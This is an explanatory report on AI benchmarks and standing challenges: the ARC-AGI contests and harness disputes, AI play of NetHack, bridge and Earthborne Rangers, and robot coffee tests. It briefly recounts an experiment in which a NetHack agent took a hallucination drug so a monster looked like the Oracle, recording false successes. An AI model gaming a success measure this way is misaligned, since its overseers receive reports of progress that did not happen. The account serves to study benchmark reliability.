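0 2 0     0 0 0      4 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 7
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  4 0 0      6 0 0  →  ?
0 0 3     0 2 3      5 0 0     5 0 0      0 0 8
```

The coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another cell. In the missing grid, the 6 falls to the bottom left corner and the 7 lands on the 8. Real grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and the rule may have several steps.

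A solver may submit two guesses for each test grid. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the solver scores 1 if either guess matches the answer exactly and 0 otherwise, even if a guess has 899 of 900 cells right. The final score is the average over all the test grids.

### Why the test is secret and the contest offline

If developers could see the test puzzles, they could train a system on the answers, and its score would no longer measure how well it handles something new. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore divides its puzzles into several sets. Anyone can train on the public ones. The foundation tests contest entries on a private evaluation set, which it never releases. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so testing them means sending puzzles out, and the foundation uses a separate "semi-private" set for this.

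The contest takes place on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entries have no internet access during scoring, so they cannot leak the private puzzles or pass them to a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. According to ARC Prize, entrants must publish their code under a permissive licence before they receive an official private score. The foundation says it requires this because it wants the whole research community to have the best methods. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5 percent, but did not publish its code, so first place went to a team with 53.5 percent.

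Contest entrants also have limited computing power. One entrant's paper, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), gives the limits as four Nvidia L4 chips and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. A given score is therefore much harder to reach in the contest than for a company that can spend as much as it likes.

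Keeping the puzzles secret does not help much if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, the model has practised something close to almost every hidden puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this happened to the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC, although the foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, though not that it had seen the hidden puzzles.

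### Contest entries and commercial models

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Large language models failed at first, with GPT-3 scoring zero on the public puzzles. In the 2024 contest, no team came close to the 85 percent needed to win the Grand Prize.

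In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a commercial model, became the first system to score above 85 percent on the semi-private set. It scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 budget and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. It was ineligible for the contest because it was closed and ran on OpenAI's servers. The ARC Prize foundation promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to keep the Grand Prize open until somebody created an efficient, open-source system that scored 85 percent.

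The foundation also made the test harder. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules have more steps, and a typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest scored 24.03 percent, at 20 cents a puzzle. By ARC Prize's count, the best commercial model at the time scored 37.6 percent. A system that added its own software to a commercial model reached 54 percent.

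| Version | Contest entries (private set, offline, open code) | Commercial models (semi-private set) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in 2020; 55.5% in 2024 (53.5% with open code) | 87.5% in December 2024; about 90% in late 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24.03% in 2025; 91.25% in 2026 | 37.6% in late 2025; 54% with added software |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 72.56% in 2026 | Standard software: 0.51% in March 2026, 81.2% by early December. Provider's own settings: 100% |

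### The results of 4 December 2026

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent on the private set, almost four times the previous year's winning score. Three other teams passed 85 percent, and the four shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the score and calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

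That prize is only loosely tied to the 85 percent mark. In March ARC Prize said it would give the Grand Prize to the top score, because 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Under its current rules, $275,000 instead goes to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and 85 percent is the condition for the bonus. But the objective stated in the rules is 85 percent on the private set within the contest's computing limits, and Chen's entry met it. Counting from the start of the 2025 contest, the challenge was 20 months old.

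All the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which the system goes on learning during the test. The NVIDIA team that won in 2025 used test-time adaptation. It generated many artificial puzzles and used them to train a model with four billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Before attempting each hidden puzzle, the system trained the model a little more on that puzzle's own examples. Teams that use this method usually make extra examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids.

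In symbolic reasoning, the system writes out the rule as an explicit program and checks it against the examples. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a purely symbolic solver, with no neural network, that searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33 percent on the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVIDIA's 2025 system, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, higher than NVIDIA's winning score, so the two methods seem to solve partly different puzzles. But 31.53 percent is far below 91.25 percent, so combining last year's best entry with a simple symbolic solver explains little of the jump.

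### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the game's idea, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

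The foundation played up to a million random moves in each game to make sure that luck alone would not complete any level after the first. To test whether two games were different enough, it looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike.

The score depends on how few actions an agent needs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that it compares the agent's actions on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. Thinking does not count as an action. Under the method that the foundation published at launch, the score for a completed level is

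(h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that takes 40 scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25 percent, while one that takes 80 scores about 6 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the other two scores 10 ÷ 21, or 48 percent.

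The formula makes weak play look even weaker. An agent that completes only the first of six levels, using four times the baseline number of actions, scores 0.3 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similar scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Scoring 100 percent is hard for people too. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

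The best verified result on the semi-private games then rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.8 percent in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2 percent later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent at the start of September. Among the models released by November, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8 percent. All of these used the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves.

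### What the model may remember

OpenAI complained in July that the harness was holding its models back. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its commercial service. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

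Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if any customer can use them and OpenAI did not develop them for this test. He conceded that the comparison is less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

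In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, while the "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best results of 62.7 percent for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9 percent for $18,817 with the adapter. With the standard harness, lowering the reasoning effort to medium cut the score to 38.6 percent and raised the cost to $48,090, because Astra needed more moves. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5 percent.

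Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which many reports compare, come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness.

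The claim in Constantin's title goes too far. Sol had much the same two settings in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3 percent. The games were different, but a gap of about 60 points is hard to explain without a better model.

Other software can make up for a weaker model, though. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan its moves. They report 95.35 percent with Sol on the public games. This somewhat overstates the system's performance, because they reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar rise for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 percent, with an open-source harness in which the model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, none of them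 hidden.

*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* objects to providers' own settings for a different reason. The preserved reasoning is encrypted, so outsiders cannot read it or pass it to another company's model. This makes an adapter score harder to study and reproduce.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment. The adapter seems fair for testing whether a machine can learn these games as efficiently as people do, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The foundation's paper counts ARC-AGI-3 as beaten when an AI system at least matches human efficiency, averaged over all the private games. GPT-6.2 Astra has met a narrower form of this criterion, since the foundation tests commercial models only on the semi-private set.

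Neither kind of score can win the prize money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100 percent, and eligible agents must run offline with open code. The best entry in 2026, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent, and Chen came second. According to ARC Prize, Tufa's entry for an earlier prize in June used a small open model that wrote and ran Python code. Contest teams design their own harnesses, so they have had to solve the memory problem themselves. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's best paper prize for a method that keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. On the rough assumption that the hidden sets are equally hard, the best open system is now level with GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and about 27 points behind the same model with the adapter.

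### A finishing line that moves

Every time machines have come close to mastering one version of the test, the foundation has produced another. It says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, which it describes in its paper as "definitionally a moving target".

The foundation's case is strongest for ARC-AGI-1. Models became far larger between 2019 and 2024 but still did badly on it. Scores rose sharply only when companies built models that reason at length before answering, so the test seems to have detected a real change. The foundation also argues that these models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and can check their answers exactly, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. A static puzzle also cannot show whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment or work out what its goal is.

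Critics say developers have learned to beat the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* takes up this criticism and describes a system by the company Poetiq that has a commercial model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. One observer objected that a solver built for ARC might be useless for anything else. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialized but the larger system behind it is meant for general use. The foundation's own finding about Gemini 3 supports the critics, because a high score that comes from practising millions of similar puzzles is not the efficient learning Chollet set out to measure.

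Part of Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 in July came from the harness, so the gap was smaller than it appeared. But the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent was measured with the standard harness throughout, so better settings cannot explain it. The foundation adds that the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs drew on the same abilities as its games: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. This is consistent with the results, though models that improve at everything would show the same pattern.

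Successes on an old version still count after a new one replaces it, but the replacement can retire a target before anyone has met it. The foundation replaced ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, before any contest entry had scored 85 percent on it. The 2026 winners reached 85 percent on harder puzzles with efficient, open systems, the result the foundation had promised to wait for.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

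### The prize that remains

The ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize was only eight months old in December 2026. Commercial models' scores have risen steadily from under 1 percent to 81 percent on the same standard harness. The ARC-AGI-3 contest has only one year's final result, but scores in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year. The prize carries over to the next annual contest.

The last few points are the difficulty. A system cannot score 100 percent if it plays even one level inefficiently, since taking 5 percent more actions than the baseline cuts that level's score to about 91 percent. With the adapter and a large budget, GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent at its four highest settings for reasoning effort, and only its successor reached 100. Chen's 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2 would not have won a prize that required 100 percent. An open, offline system has perhaps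 about an even chance of winning the $700,000 by the end of 2027. If the pass mark were 85 percent, as it was for ARC-AGI-2, a system would probably win in the next contest.

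## Unbeaten games, from NetHack to contract bridge

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 games to test machines, but machines have also struggled for years with games that people invented for fun. Two well-known examples are NetHack, a dungeon adventure from 1987, and contract bridge, a card game for two pairs of partners. A general AI model won a game of NetHack in September 2026, but no machine seems to have beaten a top human pair over a long match of the full game of bridge.

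### What a win can show

A game has fixed rules and a clear result, and a machine can play it many times, which helps separate skill from luck. Slay the Spire is a card game in which the player fights up through a tower of monsters. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that learned the game from scratch in about a month on one desktop computer and then won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting. Its true win rate is therefore very likely between 82 and 95 percent.

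The result is little evidence of ability outside Slay the Spire, because Amber Eye can't play other games. General models can, but they are much weaker at Slay the Spire. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Chen (2026) found that they win over 90 percent of games at the easiest setting but at most 20 percent at the hardest. A few months earlier, general models could barely win at all.

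A measure used in place of winning can also record false successes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Klissarov and colleagues, who trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character in NetHack's dungeon. The agent learned to take a drug that makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters appear as other creatures. When a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. The agent's recorded success rate was 40 percent, which nobody had managed before.

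### NetHack

To win NetHack, a player must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it back up and out, cross the Elemental Planes and offer it at the right altar on the Astral Plane. Players call this ascending. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so nobody can memorise a route. Death is permanent, so a player who dies has to start again from the top floor of a different dungeon.

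Permanent death makes a big difference in NetHack. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four copies of Google's model had killed the Ender Dragon, the usual goal of Minecraft, after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents played on the Easy setting, wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, and died 605 times, or about once every three minutes. Minecraft players come back to life and can often recover what they dropped, but in NetHack any one of those deaths would have ended the attempt.

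NetHack became a declared challenge for machines in 2020, when researchers at Facebook and several universities released the NetHack Learning Environment, software that lets programs play the game at high speed. The following year, the organisers of a contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, invited entrants to build a program that could win the game, but none succeeded. Programs that followed hand-written rules did much better than neural networks that had learned to play. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the ratio of median scores at more than four to one. A programmer can write down when to eat, flee or pray, but a network has to discover these things during games that usually end long before the goal is reached.

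A hand-written program, BotHack, had won years before the contest. The development log for BotHack (2014) describes an April 2014 version that ran blindly around the first floor until it was starving, then prayed for food until an angry god killed it. NetHackWiki lists BotHack as the first bot to ascend, or win the game, which it did on a public server. *Will an artificial agent ascend in NetHack*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, dates the win to 2014 and explains that it depended on "pudding farming". Hitting a black pudding with an iron weapon splits it in two, so a player could breed puddings without limit and collect the items they left behind. Later versions of the game removed the benefit.

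A second bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, and the developers soon closed that loophole too. The Manifold question therefore covered only version 3.6.6 or later, with a deadline at the end of 2024. At one point traders gave it a 12 percent chance.

Language models looked even less promising at first. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, tested them on a set of games and found they struggled particularly with NetHack. Points in NetHack are a poor guide to how close a player is to winning, so BALROG uses other measures. According to Epoch AI, these are the deepest dungeon level a model reaches, from 1 to 50, and its highest experience level, from 1 to 30. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that BALROG converts each of these into the chance that a human who got that far would go on to ascend. The start of the game counts as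 0 percent and ascension as 100. The best models of 2024 scored below 2 percent. Since most human games also end in an early death, a model could play much better and still score close to zero.

### The ascension of September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, the blogger Kenny (2026) calls this the first recorded win by an agent built on a large language model. Astra played version 3.6.7 on a public server as a dwarven Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter, and won on its third attempt, in 37,140 turns. Most people need 50,000 to 100,000 turns for their first win, according to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*.

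Kenny had tried several models in January, and they had struggled. He thought then that success would require a carefully handmade harness, but Astra built the whole harness itself. It sent moves in batches, used helper programs for the tedious parts and kept its notes in files. Astra could also consult the game's source code. That is a lot of help, but human players commonly read the code too, and the original challenge did not forbid it.

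The win meets the 2020 challenge, which had stood for six years. It also meets Manifold's stricter wording except for the deadline, which it missed by almost 21 months. Astra's single win, on its third attempt, is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 1 percent to over 80 percent.

In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe all the earlier wins, including Astra's, as narrow escapes with lucky dungeons and easy characters. They work at Antithesis, which searches software for bugs, and set a harder goal of winning quickly and reliably with any character. Their system finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80 percent of dungeons, and its median time in those dungeons is under two minutes.

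This is impressive, but the system searches through many possible versions of the same game. It can go back to an earlier moment and try something else, so dying sets it back very little. That removes the permanent death that makes NetHack frightening. The challenge still open is to build a system that gets one life in each new dungeon, plays whatever character it is given, and wins most of the time. Ryan and colleagues set their goal only in November 2026 and gave no figure for "reliably".

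Most other models are far from this level. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, had six models play NetHack in rounds of ten new games and revise their notes and tools after each round. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 improved from about 2,000 points to about 6,000, far below the usual score for a win. Claude Opus 5 went from 1,500 to 1,900, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 570 to 420. The test did not include Astra, so it is unclear how much of Astra's success came from the model and how much from its harness and the source code.

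### Contract bridge

Bridge has three parts that call for different skills. Four players in two partnerships are dealt 13 cards each and begin with an auction. A bid is a promise to win at least a certain number of the 13 tricks, with either a named suit as trumps or no trumps. The last bid becomes the contract. For example, "three no trumps" means winning at least nine tricks without a trump suit.

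The declarer, a player from the side that won the auction, then tries to make the contract. The declarer's partner lays their hand face up as the dummy, and the declarer plays both hands. The other two players defend. Each defender sees only their own hand and the dummy, and the two have to work together without talking.

Partners also use bids as a code. In a common convention, a player who answers a partner's "one no trump" with "two clubs" is asking whether the partner has four hearts or four spades, and may have hardly any clubs. Defenders signal to each other through the order in which they play small cards. The rules require each pair to explain their code to the opponents. Two programs that had trained together for millions of deals might invent an excellent code that nobody could explain to a human opponent, which would break those rules.

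A bridge player has much less to work out once the dummy is on the table. During the auction, a player sees 13 cards, and the other 39 can be dealt in about 84 quadrillion ways. The declarer later sees 26 cards, and the remaining 26 can be dealt in about 10 million ways, before clues from the bidding rule any out. This is why programs became good at declarer play first.

The usual method is to deal the hidden cards at random many times, keep the deals that fit the bidding, solve each one as if all the cards were visible, and choose the play that does best on average. But this can overestimate how well a play will do. Suppose the declarer is missing a queen, and can trap it by playing one way if the opponent on the left holds it and another way if the opponent on the right does. Because the queen is visible in every imagined deal, the program wins the trick every time and rates it as safe.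 It then has no reason to look for clues about where the queen is, and has to guess in the actual game.

In 1990 Zia Mahmood, one of the world's best players, offered a bet of £1 million that no computer would beat him at bridge. He withdrew it in 1996, after Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB had begun to find expert plays. In 1998 GIB came 12th in a field of 34 experts in a contest of declarer play. It also played Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg in a 14-deal exhibition match and lost by about six points on the scale used in team matches. The margin was narrow, but 14 deals are far too few to compare two pairs.

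The most famous result since then tested only declarer play, leaving out bidding and defence. In March 2022 the French company NukkAI held a challenge in Paris between its program NooK and eight world champions. NooK combined hand-coded rules with deep learning, which made its choices easier to explain than those of an ordinary neural network. The champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten. They were always declarer, in contracts the organisers had fixed in advance, against two copies of an older bridge program. NooK played the same cards against the same opponents, and the better average score won the set. NooK won 67 of the 80 sets. If the two sides had been equally good, a result this lopsided would happen less than once in a billion challenges.

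NooK was clearly better at this task, but the match met a narrower form of Mahmood's challenge, with no auction, defence or partner. The opponents were also much weaker than the champions, and a program may be better than a person at exploiting another program's habits.

Bidding programs have improved separately. In 2020 researchers at Facebook trained one that beat WBridge5, a former computer champion, by 0.63 match points per deal over 1,000 deals. Programs also play each other in an annual world championship, but winning it does not show how they compare with people. As of December 2026, no pair of programs appears to have played a top human pair at both bidding and card play in a public match of a few hundred deals. The challenge is 36 years old, counting from the bet, and nobody now offers the money.

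### Can a model get better at a game by playing it?

Astra needed three attempts at NetHack, which raises the question of whether today's models learn from one attempt to the next, as people do. Epoch AI built a test of this around Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The institute chose it because models are unlikely to have memorised it in training, and because nearly everything happens on cards, so weak visual perception does not explain a low score.

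A model plays the first five days of the game's story ten times. It may take notes, and only the better of its last two playthroughs counts. The model has to discover the 21 possible objectives for itself.

Results at the July launch were poor, and Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 games. Agents struggled most with fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. Agents also kept choosing the same few decks, although the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, but a more detailed one later had a larger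 effect.

The headline was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a July and August trial in which 13 people completed the test under similar conditions and were paid for up to 60 hours. Scores rose sharply when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The strongest models now score higher on average than the median person and occasionally match the best one. The highest human score is a perfect 21.

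Part of Astra's jump came from a card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel, which the best human had also used. Epoch AI banned the card and retested the newest models, so the published scores no longer depend on it.

A model could still score high because it was good at the game from the start. To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two games, both of which count, and subtracts that result from the ten-game result. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

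These figures may be too low. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, praised it as a game but thought the set-up held back learning. The agents' notes were full of irrelevant anecdotes and contained contradictions, so the auditors suggested making the agents reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. This is reasonable for predicting how a model will do with little supervision, but less useful for finding out how much it could learn with better tools.

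Singh and colleagues found similar gains in other games, though how much models improved depended heavily on the game. The models' internal settings never changed, and they could pass only files to their successors. Over 20 rounds of practice against a chess program, Claude Fable 5 raised its score in new games from 37.5 to about 73 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's chess score rose from almost nothing to 37 percent, but the model got worse at NetHack. Often, the models that improved least had a useful note or tool but failed to use it.

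### Hard, or just neglected?

The hazard of an open target, meaning the chance that it is met within the year, is the chance that someone makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If there is a 10 percent chance that anyone tries and a 60 percent chance that they succeed, the hazard is 6 percent. A target that people attempt every year with a 6 percent chance of success has the same hazard. Only the second target is hard, but both could easily stand for a decade.

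| Target | Declared | Age | Status in December 2026 | Progress class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend in NetHack | 2020 | 6 years when met | Met in September 2026 | Sudden jump |
| Ascend reliably with any character | November 2026 | Under 1 month | Open with one life per game | Only a narrower form met |
| Beat top players at full bridge | 1990 | 36 years | Apparently open | Only a narrower form met |
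| Match the best human at Earthborne Rangers | July 2026 | 5 months | Matched occasionally; no official pass mark | Sudden jump |

Researchers tried for years to build AI that could beat NetHack, but they had little success, even with software Facebook built for the purpose and a contest run by a conference. Once general models were good enough, beating the game took very little effort, and a blogger did it without writing any code. The next few models could probably win reliably with one life, if somebody is willing to pay for a hundred games.

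Earthborne Rangers had received hardly any attention before July, when Epoch AI suggested that AI companies could probably raise their scores with focused training but had not made it a priority. The improvement since then fits that view, although models also improved at nearly everything else.

Bridge looks more neglected than hard, because hidden information on its own is no longer much of a barrier, even on a small budget. The best comparison is Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of the pieces. In 2026 a program called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. It trained on 163 million games against itself and used a second neural network to guess the hidden pieces (Slashdot, *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego*, 2026). The computing cost less than $8,000 (Actu Alt Plus, *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion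 pour 8 000 dollars*, 2026).

Bridge is different because it is played in partnerships, but this may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since two copies of the same program would interpret each other's bids perfectly. Explaining those bids to human opponents is harder, though designers could avoid most of that difficulty by having the programs use a standard human bidding system. This might make the programs' bidding less accurate, but the human pair would face the same limits.

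A well-funded team that set out to beat a top pair over several hundred deals would more likely than not succeed within a year or two. But nobody seems to have announced such a project, and the prize money disappeared 30 years ago. The chance that a program meets the bridge challenge in 2027 is therefore probably low, perhaps 10 percent, though it would rise sharply if a large AI company decided to try.

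## Robots tested on making coffee and playing football

Two of the best-known challenges for robots are making coffee in a stranger's house and beating the human world champions at football. Unlike a program playing NetHack, a robot attempting either one has to cope with physical difficulties such as stiff doors, slippery cups or other players. No robot appears to have met either challenge by December 2026, when the coffee test was 19 years old and the football challenge 29.

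### What Wozniak said, and when

The coffee test comes from an interview with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that PC World published on 19 July 2007, though some accounts date the test to 2010. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from four days later, quotes much of the interview. Wozniak expected each robot to master a single task, and predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee".

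Taken literally, Wozniak's claim is already wrong, because robot arms serve coffee all day in some cafés. But he was describing a harder task, which included walking to a house, opening the door properly, going the wrong way and turning back, finding the kitchen and working out which object might be the coffee machine. He thought that nobody could program all this, and that a robot would have to learn it by watching people, who take 10 or 20 years to learn it themselves.

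Charcoal Design replied that Wozniak had confused learning with problem-solving. It argued that anyone can find the kitchen in a friend's house within seconds, and that Deep Blue never learned chess, because its programmers did the learning and wrote down the results. Wozniak now looks closer to the truth on this point, because the home robots that have come nearest to his task mostly learned from human demonstrations, and very little of their skill comes from hand-written instructions.

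Wozniak gave no rules for a test. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall supplied them after a 2009 workshop on AGI, in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment and has to:

1. ring or knock, explain itself, and go in when invited;
2. find the kitchen;
3. find the coffee, the equipment and a cup;
4. make the coffee the way the householder likes it;
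5. serve it in another room.

The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, such as which cupboard the coffee is in, but nobody may help it physically. Hall did not mention teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, but it would defeat the purpose of the test because a person would then be making the coffee.

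Looser versions also circulate. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak later challenged some entrepreneur to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup. That is easier in one respect, because a team could build a copy of his kitchen and practise in it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the popular version, in which a machine that passes has achieved AGI. Wozniak's 2007 remarks did not go that far, and Hall called the task only a *pons asinorum*, a first serious hurdle, for an AGI with a body. This section uses Hall's rules because only they are precise enough to judge. Counting from them, the challenge is 17 years old.

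Hall argued that the test would be hard to cheat because hand-coding every skill for every kitchen would cost more than building a coffee maker into the robot. The only economical approach would be a robot that can learn any household chore. This argument was reasonable in 2009 but is weaker now. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to produce training data. A company with enough puppeteers and kitchens could train a robot specifically to make coffee, much as developers trained on millions of ARC puzzles. That robot might pass Hall's test without being able to do other chores, such as making toast.

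### Coffee in a known kitchen

Several robots can do the fourth step. In January 2024 the company Figure showed its humanoid, Figure 01, operating a Keurig pod machine after learning from video of people doing it. The robot put in the pod, closed the lid and pressed the button without a remote operator. Figure had chosen the machine and set up the scene, and the evidence was one video.

A University of Edinburgh study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025) covered more of the task, using a robot arm fixed in place. The language model GPT-4 turned a person's request in ordinary language into a plan, with help from a library of worked examples. Cameras and a force sensor let the arm adjust while it moved, for instance if someone shifted the cup. The arm opened a drawer, found what it needed, made the coffee and poured it. It also decorated a plate.

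The Figure and Edinburgh robots have met a narrower form of the coffee test, although some writers cite their results as evidence that robots have nearly passed the full test. In both cases the developers had prepared the place where the robot worked, and an arm fixed to a bench cannot enter a house, find the kitchen or carry a cup to the living room.

The best evidence of reliability comes from the start-up Physical Intelligence. In November 2025 it reported that a robot running its model π*0.6 had made espresso drinks on a professional machine for 13 hours. The model had learned first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts and from people correcting its mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this extra training roughly halved the failure rate. But making coffee repeatedly on one machine doesn't show that a robot could do it in an unfamiliar house, which might have a stovetop pot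 and a jar with a tight lid.

### Unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a robot in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The robot had wheels and two arms, and ran an earlier model called π0.5. Its tasks included putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. It worked without a remote operator, and the researchers scored each attempt by how many steps the robot completed.

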